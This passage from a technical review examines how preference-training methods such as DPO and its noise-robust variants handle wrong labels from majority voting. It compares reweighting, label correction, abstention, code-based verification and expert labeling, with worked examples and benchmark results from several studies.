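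The two studies differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Geng and colleagues trained models with seven or eight billion parameters and mostly used teachers of similar or lower quality. Curci and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on some pairs that ranked Gemma 2 27B's response above Gemma 2 9B's, which resembles the 72B-over-32B case that hurt Tülu. Length may also play a part. Qwen3-4B wrote the longer response in 82% of its pairs with Qwen3-0.6B, while the chosen responses in Geng and colleagues' best dataset were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones. Curci and colleagues didn't manipulate style directly, so they have only indirect evidence that it causes the poor results.

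A larger pool of teachers should weaken such shortcuts, because no single habit then distinguishes the chosen response. When Curci and colleagues drew responses from nine models and ranked the models by benchmark scores instead of using a judge, three of four students improved more than with fixed pairs. Gemma2-2B gained 2.00 points instead of 0.82. The fourth student did not benefit, and judged data was still clearly better.

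### Pairs in which both answers are wrong

One wrong answer can also be better than another. If the shortest path through a network has length 5, a path of length 8 is a better attempt than one of length 11. In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) used gold labels to remove every correct response and trained Llama3-8B with DPO on the wrong ones that remained. The four tasks were shortest paths, short biographies, a fill-in-the-blank test of knowledge and a test of common sense. Accuracy rose by 4.5 points on average. On shortest paths, the best run raised it from 14.2% to 30.3%, while the common-sense results barely changed.

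Yao and colleagues compared several signals for ordering wrong answers, judging each against task-specific measures such as path length. Vote share ranked the better answer first only about 56% of the time. GPT-4o scores did so 64% of the time when they kept the half of the pairs with the largest score differences, and 71% when they kept the top tenth. If the 56% figure carries over to ScPO, which builds many pairs of two wrong answers on hard questions, the order of those pairs is only slightly better than chance.

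However, better ordering did not reliably lead to better training. Pairs ordered correctly by the task measures raised accuracy on shortest paths only to between 18% and 23%, less than the best pairs scored by GPT-4o did. Some of this difference is probably noise, because the test sets had only about 40 to 60 questions each. But part of the gain may also have come from something other than the order, such as practice with the format. Training on the same pairs with their order reversed would help to settle this.

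The study also tested a weaker model, Llama3-8B, as the judge. When scoring wrong answers written by GPT-4o, it chose the better one 65% of the time on average across tasks, compared with 52% for GPT-4o scoring its own. This would be encouraging for weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one, but the gap depends partly on the knowledge test. All the accuracies for GPT-4o's answers on that test in this comparison are multiples of 0.2, so they may rest on as few as five pairs. Without that test, the averages are 60% and 56%. Zhu and colleagues (2024) used a weak-to-strong approach without a judge. They trained a 7B model on the difference between two weak models, a 1.5B model before and after its own preference training.

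### Model size compared with votes

Votes order individual pairs more reliably than model size does. On MATH, Qwen 2.5 3B scores 63.1 and the 1.5B model 41.6, so pairs from these two teachers would have an accuracy gap of 21.5 points. ScPO's pairs had a gap of 57 points at its preferred threshold. A vote threshold can also remove doubtful questions, which model size can't do because it is the same for every question.

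Ordering pairs by model size has an advantage over majority votes because its errors are less likely to match the student's. A wrong majority label is the student's own mistake, so it aligns with the student's error, which the theorem's condition excludes. A larger teacher also makes mistakes, but it has no special tendency to make the same ones as the student, except where both learned them from similar data.

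The difference remains even when the student serves as its own larger teacher, as in the experiment with Llama 8B and 3B. Replacing ℓ_a with p_a in the formula for two teachers gives

$$\pi_a \propto \frac{p_a^{\,1+1/\beta}}{s_a^{\,1/\beta}}.$$

The numerator is the sharpening that probabilistic vote labels produce. The denominator reduces the share of answers that a weaker model would also give. With the shares from the restaurant table and β = 0.5, the correct answer rises from 35% to 76%, whereas sharpening alone lowers it to 30%. The calculation assumes that the smaller model is much less likely than the student to find the correct answer but almost as likely to make the common mistake. The actual gain of 0.4 points suggests that real pairs of models seldom differ in this way, or that little of the difference carries over to new questions.

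The reward-model pairs in the ScPO study showed that an outside signal is not always better than a vote. Geng and colleagues didn't compare size with votes on the same questions, so it is unclear whether size-ordered pairs would correct the wrong majority answers that votes reinforce.

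## Reweighting and noise-robust losses

Several variants of DPO are meant to limit the damage from wrongly ordered pairs using only the labels and the model's own probabilities. Most come from work on human and AI preferences, where *ROPO* (2024) reports that many studies have found noise levels of 20–40%. Noise from majority votes is different because the errors concentrate on particular questions.

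### Correcting for a known flip rate

Suppose that a random share ε of the pairs have their chosen and rejected responses swapped. Write ℓ(m) = −log σ(βm) for the DPO loss on a pair with margin m, so that ℓ(−m) is the loss on the same pair with its labels swapped. Eric Mitchell's conservative DPO (2023) averages the two, a technique known as label smoothing:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m).$$

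Smoothing replaces the factor σ(−βm) in DPO's gradient with σ(−βm) − ε. The gradient for a pair reaches zero when σ(βm) = 1 − ε, and beyond that point the loss pulls the margin back. With ε = 0.2 and β = 0.5, the gradient is zero at a margin of about 2.8. Smoothing therefore gives hard labels a finite optimum, which they otherwise lack, and this guards against overconfidence in any one label.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, object that this loss is biased, since its average over random flips is not the DPO loss on clean labels. Their own loss subtracts the swapped term instead of adding it:

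$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rob}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Robust DPO's gradient factor is σ(−βm) + ε/(1 − 2ε). With ε = 0.2, it is 0.83 at the start of a round, compared with 0.5 for DPO and 0.3 for conservative DPO. If four in five pairs are in the right order, the average push towards the correct response is 0.8 × 0.83 − 0.2 × 0.83 = 0.5, the same as DPO would give with clean labels. This equality holds at any margin. But on a reversed pair, robust DPO pushes harder in the wrong direction than DPO does. Its push also never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), which is one third when ε = 0.2, however large the margin becomes.

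The correction depends on every label flipping independently with the same known probability, which must be below one half. The theory of Chowdhury and colleagues implies that, at a flip rate of ε, robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO on clean labels, which is 2.8 times as many at 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

They tested the losses by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews after swapping 40% of the labels at random. A sentiment classifier gave the reviews an average score of 0.99 with robust DPO, 0.88 with DPO and 0.83 with conservative DPO. DPO on clean labels also reached 0.99, so robust DPO recovered all the performance lost to noise in this test. However, the researchers had created the noise themselves, so it met the assumption exactly.

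### The same flip rate on different questions

In a set of 100 questions with two possible answers each, a model might give the correct answer 55% of the time on 80 questions and 45% of the time on the other 20. With enough votes, majority voting orders every pair from the 80 questions correctly and reverses every pair from the other 20. A developer who checks a random sample of pairs against an answer key will measure a flip rate of about 20% and may set ε to 0.2.

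The table compares this case with one where 20% of each question's pairs are reversed. It shows the table model's single-sample accuracy with β = 0.5 at each loss's optimum, or in the limit if the optimum is infinite. Before training, accuracy is 53% on all questions and 45% on the 20.

| Loss | Even flips, all questions | Even flips, the 20 | Concentrated flips, all questions | Concentrated flips, the 20 |
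|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 95% | 93% | 80% | 0% |
| Conservative DPO | 83% | 79% | 77% | 5% |
| Robust DPO | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0% |

With even flips, four fifths of the labels on every question favor the correct answer, so all three losses train the model towards it, and robust DPO removes the effect of the noise. With concentrated flips, all the labels on the 20 questions favor the wrong answer, so both corrected losses still train the model towards the wrong answer. Conservative DPO stops before the correct answer disappears, but it multiplies the odds of the wrong one by 16. Robust DPO reaches the same limit as DPO, and its initial gradient is 1.67 times as large.

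In a real model, questions share parameters, so training on the 80 questions may still correct some of the 20. The noise-corrected losses add little to this effect. At zero margin, each loss scales the DPO gradient of every pair by the same constant, so the first update has the same direction as DPO's. The constant acts like a change in the learning rate, which Adam largely cancels.

A separate flip rate ε for each question would solve the problem. If ε is 1, both formulas reduce to ℓ(−m), which swaps the labels. But the developer would have to know which 20 questions need their labels swapped.

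Qu and colleagues allow the flip rate to vary between pairs and learn a weight for each one. Let η be the true probability that response a is better than response b, and q the probability that the label says so. To restore the clean optimum, the weights g⁺ and g⁻ on the two possible labels must satisfy

$$\log\frac{g^+}{g^-} = \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

Since η is unknown, a small network sets the weight from how much training has raised or lowered the probability of each response. To train this network without clean labels, the method translates each prompt into Chinese and back and rewards weights under which the model keeps the same preference. This can expose labels that make the model's preferences unstable. However, a model that leaves out the appetizer in the restaurant question will probably do so after back-translation too. And if every pair for a question is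 reversed, positive weights can't make training favor the correct answer. Qu and colleagues report gains on summarization and dialogue at medium and high noise rates, again with randomly flipped labels.

### Favoring pairs the model already orders as labeled

DPO pushes hardest on pairs whose margin disagrees with their label. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) introduced Dr.DPO, which counteracts this and takes only one extra line of code. For a batch of N pairs with margins m_i, its loss is

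$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr}} = -T\log\left[\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \sigma(\beta m_i)^{1/T}\right],$$

where T is a positive temperature. This multiplies the usual gradient of each pair by a weight proportional to σ(βm_i)^{1/T}, scaled so that the weights average one. Pairs that the model has learned to order as labeled get more weight and pairs that resist their labels get less. A lower temperature makes the difference larger. "Dr" stands for "distributionally robust", a term that usually describes training on the least favorable reweighting of the data, whereas these weights favor the pairs with the lowest loss.

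Dr.DPO suits isolated errors that the rest of the data contradict. If an unlucky sample reverses a pair, training on other pairs may keep that pair's margin negative, and Dr.DPO then reduces its influence. A pair from a wrong population majority is more likely to gain weight, because its label agrees with the model's usual answer. Dr.DPO would help with such a pair only if training on other questions pushed against the wrong label strongly enough to keep its margin low.

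PC-Dr.DPO, the full method in the 2026 study of majority labels by Wang and colleagues, applies this weighting separately to the pairs from each question. It sets the temperature to

$$T_x = T_0\,v_x,$$

where v_x is the vote share of the most frequent answer to question x and T_0 is 2 in their experiments. The table gives the gradient factors for an invented question with two pairs, one with σ(βm) = 0.8 and the other with 0.2.

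| Method and vote share | Pair that agrees with its label | Pair that disagrees | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| PC-Dr.DPO, share near 100% | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| PC-Dr.DPO, share of 50% | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| PC-Dr.DPO, share of 25% | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.47 |

When the majority is weaker, the method relies less on the pair that disagrees and makes a smaller update overall. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that a lower temperature reduces an upper bound on the size of the update. The method is meant to address error from drawing too few samples, and they state that it does not identify cases where the population majority is wrong.

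The weights can't separate right labels from wrong ones within a question, because all of its pairs use the same pseudo-label as the chosen answer. If that answer is wrong, every chosen response is wrong. When a model settles on a wrong answer, that answer's vote share approaches 100%, so the method gives those pairs the most weight.

In practice, the weights probably differ much less than in the table. Wang and colleagues use a β of 0.1 and reset the reference model at every step, which returns all margins to zero. Even if a step moved two pairs to margins of 1 and −1, σ(βm) would be only 0.525 and 0.475. At a vote share of 25%, one pair would get 1.22 times the weight of the other.

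### What PC-Dr.DPO achieved

Wang and colleagues compared PC-Dr.DPO with three reinforcement-learning methods on five models and six benchmarks, and report that it matched or beat the strongest of the three in 24 of 30 settings. Of those 24, their table shows 18 wins and four ties. The other two, AIME 2025 with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, count as matches only because all four methods collapsed.

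On MATH-500, PC-Dr.DPO scored 0.3 to 2.4 points higher than reinforcement learning on votes. The largest differences came from settings where a baseline failed. For example, PC-Dr.DPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct by 5.8 points on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, where reinforcement learning on votes caused a steep drop. None of the baselines was ordinary online DPO with the same votes, so these comparisons don't show how much the reweighting contributed.

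The full method has two other components. One replaces the vote count with a score: each response is scored by how much the previous update raised its log-probability, and the answer whose responses have the highest total becomes the pseudo-label. The other is a cache that stores the responses to a question the first time they all agree. If a later pseudo-label differs from the stored answer, the method fine-tunes on the stored responses instead of the new pairs. This reduces forgetting, but it can also preserve a unanimous mistake.

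To measure the contribution of each component, Wang and colleagues removed them one at a time:

| Model and benchmark | Change | Accuracy with the change | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, AMC | Same temperature for every question | 42.0 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, AMC | Vote counts instead of scores | 44.6 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, MATH-500 | Same temperature for every question | 72.3 | 73.3 |
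| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, MATH-500 | Vote counts instead of scores | 71.4 | 73.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH-500 | No cache | 56.3 | 58.4 |

These gains are modest, and the results table gives no range over repeated runs. The largest gain, 3.8 points on AMC, corresponds to about three of its 83 problems. The version with a constant temperature still reweights pairs, so the ablation tests the effect of tying the temperature to the vote share but not the effect of reweighting itself.

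### Abstaining and labeling rare answers as wrong

A developer can also decline to pick a winner when the vote is unclear. ScPO's threshold does this when the top answer has few votes. *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also considers the runner-up, and applies its rule in GRPO. An answer gets a positive label only if its vote share is at least 0.375 and it leads the second most frequent answer by more than 0.125. If three answers have shares of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, the top answer gets no positive label because it leads by only 0.10.

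Their argument for abstaining concerns the way GRPO scales rewards. If a fraction f of the responses get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, each rewarded response has a normalized score of √((1 − f)/f). That is 1 when half the responses agree and 2.6 when one in eight does, so a weak majority gives each of its responses a strong push. (It also has fewer responses to push. The total, f times the score, is 0.5 in the first case and 0.33 in the second.)

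When no answer qualifies, the method can still learn from answers that look wrong. It gives an answer a negative label if its vote share is below 0.125 and the model was at least as uncertain as average while writing the responses that led to it. Yan and colleagues measure uncertainty by the entropy of next-token probabilities, averaged over each response. Answers with a positive label get their vote share p as the reward, and those with a negative label get a negative reward of p − 0.125. The method also subtracts 0.1 times the amount by which an answer's entropy exceeds the question's average from the reward of every response that gave that answer.

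Suppose 32 responses to the restaurant question include ten that end in 96, eight in 108, two in 90, and the rest in various other answers. The share of 96 is 0.31, so the method abstains. If only 90 gets a negative label, and ignoring the entropy term, its two responses score −0.0625 and the others score zero. Normalization changes these scores to −3.9 and +0.26. The update reduces the share of 90. It doesn't choose between 96 and 108, but it slightly favors 96 because its ten positive scores add up to more than the eight for 108.

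This approach addresses weak majorities, whether they come from too few samples or from a model that is unsure, but a wrong answer with 60% of the votes and a clear lead still gets a positive label. Negative labels can also penalize the correct answer on hard questions, where it is often rare. The entropy condition prevents this only if the model is more certain than average when it writes the correct solution. ScPO's rejected responses act as a kind of negative label, but ScPO has no entropy condition.

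With 32 responses per question, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 34.7% over five benchmarks using Yan and colleagues' method and 33.1% using TTRL. Their method scored higher on AIME 2025 (8.4% versus 2.6%) but lower on Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions (29.5% versus 31.6%). Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 49.3% with their method and 41.6% with TTRL. Most of that gain came from Minerva, where their method reached 41.6%, while TTRL peaked at 14.5% and then declined. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 2.8 points. Abstention and negative labels may therefore help most by preventing failures, though these results don't show how they would work with preference pairs.

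### Letting the model reverse a label

The reweighting methods above change how much each pair affects training, but the label still determines which response the model is trained to prefer. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) lets the model's own margin override the label. Its method, posterior label correction, treats each pair as a mixture of three cases: the label is right, the label is reversed, or the two responses are about equally good.

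Let z be the pair's margin after subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation. The three cases get the scores

$$s_{\text{right}} = b_1+\frac{z}{\tau_1},\qquad s_{\text{reversed}} = b_2-\frac{z}{\tau_1},\qquad s_{\text{tie}} = b_3-\frac{|z|}{\tau_2},$$

where the b's and τ's are constants that the developer sets. A softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. With equal b's and both τ's at 1, a pair at z = −2 gets a weight of 0.96 on "reversed" and 0.02 on each of the others. These weights then mix three losses: ordinary DPO, DPO with the labels swapped, and a loss that pulls the margin towards zero.

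Early margins are unreliable, so training begins with ordinary DPO. The corrected loss then gains influence gradually, mainly on pairs where one case has a clear majority of the weight. In tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the full method won an average of 59.0% of comparisons with a DPO-trained model. It won only 48.9% without the initial DPO period and the focus on clear-majority pairs. It won 51.6% without the option to reverse labels, so the reversals accounted for much of the gain.

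When Cho and colleagues randomly swapped 30% of the labels, Qwen2.5-1.5B trained with PLC-DPO still won 61.9% of comparisons on a set of dialogue prompts against a model trained by DPO on the original labels. Dr.DPO won 33.8%. A reward model judged these comparisons, and the data were general preferences over responses, not majority votes.

The weights don't estimate how many labels are wrong. With 5% of labels deliberately corrupted, the average weight on "reversed" was 0.27, and with 30% it was 0.47. The original data contain some errors, but the standardization also contributes. Because z compares each margin with the average margin, some pairs will fall below the average even if every label is right.

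A method that corrects labels using the model's current preferences could confirm the model's own mistakes. Cho and colleagues tested for this in three ways. First, they swapped 20% of the labels. The swapped pairs got an average weight of 0.47 on "reversed", compared with 0.20 for the untouched pairs, and a randomly chosen swapped pair ranked above a randomly chosen untouched one 73% of the time. Second, they compared the weights with an independent reward model's judgements on 8,000 unaltered pairs. Pairs on which the reward model disagreed with the label ranked above the others 78% of the time. Third, they extended the initial DPO period from 7% to 30% of training. If early mistakes had been reinforcing themselves, the delay should have made the method noticeably better at finding swapped pairs, but the 73% figure hardly changed.

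These results are good evidence that the margin can reveal random errors. Most of the data in such a test remain correct, so the model can learn the general pattern and detect the exceptions. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the margin may mislead when the trained model and the reference model share a systematic error. With majority labels, the same model also produces the labels, so the trained model, the reference model and the labels can all contain the same error.

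On the 20 questions with reversed pairs, the result would depend on what the model learns from the other 80. If it learns to count every item on a bill, the margin on a pair that prefers 96 to 108 may grow more slowly than the rest, and PLC-DPO could correctly reverse the label. If nothing in the other questions contradicts the mistake, the margin will probably grow as fast as the others, and the method will treat the label as correct. PLC-DPO could also reverse correct labels on hard questions because the model learns them slowly. Comparing the reversals with gold labels on a set of majority pairs would show which of these happens most often.

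## What votes cannot reveal, and what outside checks add

Reweighted and noise-corrected losses use the same inputs as plain DPO: the questions, the model's responses and probabilities, and the votes. These inputs would be the same whichever answer was correct, so no loss can recover the correct answer from them alone.

### Two answer keys, one trained model

Suppose two answer keys differ only on the restaurant bill question, where the first lists 108 and the second lists 96. The model's responses are the same whichever key is right, so the votes, the preference pairs, the loss and (with the same random seed) the trained model are also the same. A method that never consults the key therefore can't favor 108 under the first key and 96 under the second.

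Let p₀ and q₀ be the model's probabilities of answering 108 and 96 before training, and p and q the probabilities afterwards. Accuracy on this question changes by p − p₀ under the first key and by q − q₀ under the second. The two changes add up to

$$(p+q)-(p_0+q_0)\;\le\;1-p_0-q_0.$$

If 108 starts with probability 0.35 and 96 with 0.45, the right-hand side is 0.20, the total probability of all other answers. Training can raise accuracy under both keys by taking probability from those answers. Once that probability is used up, any further gain under one key lowers accuracy under the other.

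For N questions with two possible answers each, there are 2^N possible answer keys, and any model's average accuracy over all of them is 50%. Training on votes works in practice because real answer keys aren't arbitrary and the most common answer is usually correct. That this holds for a given model and set of questions is an assumption that can't be checked from the votes alone.

The original bill can't come to 96, but the same problem arises with two real questions. In a second version, the restaurant could give the family the appetizer for free, making the correct total 80 + 16 = 96. A model that tends to ignore the appetizer might produce the same votes on both versions, and its majority answer would be right only on the second.

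Although the argument shows that a correction isn't guaranteed, training on other questions can still correct the model's answer from 96 to 108 through shared parameters, as Wilson and colleagues observed for some wrong majorities. The same training would have moved the model to 108 even if 96 had been correct.

### Errors that the votes hide

If seven of eight responses end in 96 and one ends in the correct answer, 108, the majority passes every threshold ScPO uses, and the pair that prefers 96 gets a weight of 0.75. A high vote share is also weaker evidence than it looks. Khanbayov and Kurban prove that the winner's share in a finite sample is too high on average, because luck partly decides which answer wins. If a model splits evenly between two answers, the winner gets about 64% of eight votes on average. The share of response pairs that agree doesn't have this bias, but it measures only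 how concentrated the answers are.

When all eight responses give the same wrong answer, there is no rejected response to form a pair. If a model gives that answer 95% of the time, this happens in about two thirds of samples of eight. The question then does no direct harm, but it doesn't correct the model either. ScPO's eight extra responses, sampled at a higher temperature, can make such a question harmful, because the unanimous answer remains the chosen one and a correct response among the extra eight may become the rejected one. The extra responses are useful when the unanimous answer is right, but the votes don't show whether it is.

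The correct answer may also be missing from the sample. If the model gives it 1% of the time, eight responses miss it in 92% of cases and 64 responses in 53%. Even an answer key is of limited use then, because it can only rank responses that exist. Prasad and colleagues could build gold pairs for only about 2,700 of the 6,700 MATH training questions in the first round. For the other 4,000, the responses were either all correct or all wrong. Prasad and colleagues don't report how many fell into each group, but a model that solves 14% of the test questions will rarely give eight correct responses to the same question, so most of them probably had no correct response. Training on questions with no correct response would require many more samples or a solution from another source.

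### Faulty reasoning and unearned confidence

A vote on final answers ignores how each response reached its answer. Jang and colleagues found faulty reasoning in many responses with a popular and correct answer, and Khanbayov and Kurban's data suggest the same for charts. In separate queries, they asked three untrained models for the values needed to work out each answer. The models got at least one of these values wrong on about 80% of the questions. But they answered roughly 60% of the questions correctly, so on at least 40% of all questions they gave the correct answer but got a value wrong. This is only a rough indication of faulty reasoning, because a model can compare two bars correctly even if it misjudges both heights. Khanbayov and Kurban also didn't check whether the separate queries capture what the model reads when it answers the main question.

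Checking against an answer key doesn't test the reasoning either, since the key contains only final answers. Ye and colleagues tried to direct training towards the reasoning by leaving the answer tokens out of the GRPO update. This prevented the collapse to a single answer. They interpret the higher accuracy as a sign of better reasoning, but accuracy on final answers can't show whether the reasoning behind correct answers improved. The reward also still depends on the vote, so training reinforces reasoning that leads to a wrong majority answer along with sound reasoning.

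Confidence can also grow while accuracy falls. In all five fine-tuning runs on charts, accuracy on the new chart types fell while agreement rose. The extreme case is the reinforcement-learning run in which nearly every answer became 1.

Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) report a more favorable result in *COACT*. They trained Llama3-8B for four rounds on a mixture of vote-ordered pairs and expert-checked pairs. Between the first and fourth rounds, the correlation between vote share and accuracy on test questions rose from 0.87 to 0.97 on GSM8K and from 0.91 to 0.98 on MATH. This suggests that vote shares became a better guide to which answers were right. But a high correlation doesn't mean that vote share matches accuracy. If answers with 50% of the votes were right 20% of the time and answers with 90% were right 60% of the time, the correlation would be perfect, but each vote share would still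 be 30 points higher than the accuracy. The expert labels may also have contributed to the improvement.

### Gold labels combined with votes

An answer key breaks the tie between 96 and 108. Prasad and colleagues tested a semi-supervised version of ScPO that uses gold labels for the original training questions and votes for additional questions written by a language model. Pairs based on gold labels get a weight of 1, and pairs based on votes keep their usual weight. The table shows percent accuracy after two rounds, first for a single greedy response and then for a vote over eight responses.

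| Model and benchmark | Votes only | Gold pairs only | Gold pairs and votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, GSM8K | 63.91 / 71.11 | 64.29 / 72.56 | 66.64 / 74.75 |
| Llama-3 8B, MATH | 19.72 / 24.58 | 20.32 / 26.88 | 20.48 / 26.92 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, GSM8K | 64.22 / 75.13 | 65.50 / 79.61 | 68.46 / 79.75 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, MATH | 23.20 / 30.10 | 22.86 / 32.30 | 24.36 / 32.64 |

With Llama-3 8B, the extra questions added 2.35 points to greedy accuracy on GSM8K but only 0.16 on MATH, which is well within sampling error. Training with the extra questions was 1.24 points ahead on MATH after the first round, so they may have sped up training more than they improved the final model. Llama-3.1 8B gained 1.5 points on MATH, so the benefit on MATH depends on the model.

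Gold labels and votes also seem to improve different things. Gold pairs and votes gave similar greedy accuracy, with differences between −0.3 and 1.3 points, but majority accuracy was 1.5 to 4.5 points higher with gold pairs in all four cases. Adding voted questions to the gold pairs raised greedy accuracy in every case, but raised majority accuracy by less than half a point in three of the four. We would expect this if gold labels change which answer wins the vote, and votes mainly teach the model to give the winning answer more reliably. However, the runs also differ in the number of pairs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label type. Wilson and colleagues found a similar split in reinforcement learning.

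Reinforcement learning results also suggest that gold labels matter most on harder problems. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH problems with either gold or majority-vote rewards. On GSM8K, the model scored 90.8% with gold labels and 90.5% with votes. The gap was 4 points on MATH-500, 8 on AMC and 7 on AIME 2025, where the scores were 11.3% with gold labels and 4.2% with votes. Harder benchmarks have more wrong majorities, so this fits the argument from the two answer keys. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, though, the average over nine benchmarks differed by only 0.6 points.

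### Asking the same question in another form

A developer without an answer key may still know that two questions must have the same answer. Khanbayov and Kurban used this by drawing the same data in eight styles. For their three models, a vote over the eight drawings was right 70.1%, 62.6% and 62.4% of the time, compared with 64.4%, 56.3% and 57.6% for a vote over eight responses to a single drawing. Changing the drawing therefore exposed errors that resampling repeated. Most of the variation in answers came from switching between two plotting programs, so it matters more what a developer changes than how many changes they make.

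This improves the votes, but they still measure only agreement. If a model misreads a logarithmic axis in every style, it gives the same wrong answer for all eight drawings, and the developer can't tell from the votes that the answer is wrong.

### Checking answers by running code

Liao and colleagues add a check that doesn't rely on agreement. Their method uses reinforcement learning on votes, without preference pairs. A second language model, the verifier, reads the question and a response and writes a short Python program to recompute the answer. If the program's output matches the response's final answer, the response counts as verified and gets several votes instead of one (five in the main setting).

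Suppose five responses to the restaurant question end in 96, two in 108 and one in 90. If the check verifies only the two correct responses, 108 gets 10 votes and 96 gets 5, so the label changes to 108. The label still changes if the check also wrongly verifies one of the responses ending in 96, because 108 then wins by 10 votes to 9. If it wrongly verifies two, 96 wins by 13 to 10. When all eight responses end in 96, no weight can change the label, because the method only chooses among answers in the sample.

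With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy on AIME 2024 was 20.8% after training with verified votes and 15.8% with ordinary votes. The gains on AMC (50.9% versus 48.9%) and MATH-500 (74.6% versus 73.0%) were smaller than the variation between runs. But verified votes gave higher accuracy in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, which is hard to attribute to chance. With 16 responses per question, training with verified votes reached 20.0% on AIME 2024 and used 60% fewer tokens than ordinary voting with 64 responses.

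Verification changed fewer labels than these results might suggest: 5.4% of majority answers on AIME 2024, 10.8% on AMC and 12.9% on MATH-500. The share was smallest on AIME 2024, where about four in five majority answers were wrong. For the untrained model, verification raised the accuracy of a vote over 16 responses from 19.2% to 20.8% on AIME 2024 and from 65.0% to 65.5% on MATH-500. If the two sets of figures are comparable, many of the changes on MATH-500 must have replaced one wrong answer with another, or a correct answer with a wrong one.

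The interpreter does the arithmetic reliably, but a language model still has to turn the question into a program. If the verifier's program also leaves out the appetizer, it computes 80 × 1.2, gets 96 and confirms the mistake. Liao and colleagues instruct the verifier to work from the question and not to assume that the response is correct, which reduces this risk without removing it. On the responses of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the verifier was right 73.2% of the time. A smaller verifier with half a billion parameters often just copied the response's answer into a print statement, so every such response passed. Training with this smaller verifier gave an average accuracy of 14.3%, compared with 15.7% with ordinary votes.

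When a model verifies its own answers, the benefit of the check varies by model. On AIME 2024, self-verification kept most of the gain for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B, but less than a fifth of it for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The separate verifier for that last model solved only 1.7% of AIME problems on its own, so its advantage probably came from writing better programs or making different mistakes.

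The largest gain came on a task where the tool could settle the whole question. In knights-and-knaves puzzles, the solver has to work out which characters always lie and which always tell the truth. Liao and colleagues had the verifier translate the puzzle into logical constraints for a program that checks whether they can all hold. Accuracy was 52.1% before training, 48.6% after training on ordinary votes, and 78.5% after training with the check.

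### Expert labels for confident answers

Expert time is expensive, so a developer might send the expert only the questions with the most divided votes. The expert then won't see errors that most responses share. If seven of eight responses end in 96 and 96 is wrong, the question goes into training with the wrong label, without expert review.

Xu and colleagues try to avoid this with CoAct. In each round, it builds pairs as ScPO does and sends 300 to an expert. Half are the pairs with the lowest agreement. The other half come from questions with high agreement that look unlike those the model is known to solve. To find these, CoAct represents each question by the model's internal state, measures the distance to the nearest question with an expert-verified answer, and picks the most distant ones. The expert confirms or reverses the order of each pair. In the experiments, the "expert" was GPT-5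 with access to the gold answers, and results were similar when it didn't have them.

The distance rule finds errors. In the fourth round with Llama3-8B, 82.6% of the high-agreement pairs it selected on GSM8K were wrong, as were 87.3% on MATH. Choosing the pairs with the least agreement within the same group gave 70.4% and 74.2%, and random choice gave much lower rates. Xu and colleagues don't define "wrong" here, which matters because the expert can only reorder the two responses. If the correct answer is 108, the expert can fix a pair that ranks 96 above 108, but neither order of 96 and 90 teaches the model the correct answer.

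It is less clear whether finding these errors raises accuracy. The table shows percent accuracy for Llama3-8B after four rounds with 300 expert labels each. WebInstruct is a set of physics questions, only 156 of which are in the test set.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5 | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| Expert labels, random questions | 34.6 | 12.1 | 9.6 |
| Expert labels, questions with uncertain responses and preferences | 39.4 | 13.1 | 14.9 |
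| Expert labels, CoAct's selection | 36.4 | 12.0 | 13.5 |
| CoAct's selection and vote labels | 41.2 | 12.1 | 15.2 |
| The same, plus new questions labeled by vote | 43.6 | 14.5 | 16.0 |

With expert labels alone, CoAct's selection did worse on all three benchmarks than selecting only for uncertainty, and on MATH it did no better than random choice. Its lead comes from the vote-labeled pairs, which the competing methods didn't use. The search for confident errors might still help mainly by cleaning the vote-labeled set, because each pair the expert checks leaves that set. This benefit wouldn't appear in a run on expert labels alone. Measuring it would require keeping the vote labels and using all 300 expert labels on low-agreement questions. Xu and colleagues don't report that comparison, or one with votes alone.

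Vote labels can also do harm when the model is weak. After one round of training, CoAct scored 8.5% on MATH, compared with 11.4% for training on expert labels for random questions. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to noisy vote labels from a model that started below 5%.

They also give a theorem that supports mixing the two sources. If a share ε of the vote labels is wrong, N_v vote labels are equivalent to N_v(1 − 2ε)² expert labels. At an error rate of 20%, 700 vote labels would add the equivalent of 252 expert labels to the 300 from the expert. But like robust DPO, the theorem assumes that labels flip independently, so it doesn't cover cases where the majority is wrong.

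The distance rule can miss errors too, because it selects unusual questions and a model can make a consistent mistake on an ordinary one. The restaurant bill resembles many shopping problems that the model solves correctly, so CoAct would probably leave its label unchanged. Checking a random sample of high-agreement answers finds fewer errors per label checked, but it can catch mistakes of this kind and gives an unbiased estimate of how many confident labels are wrong.
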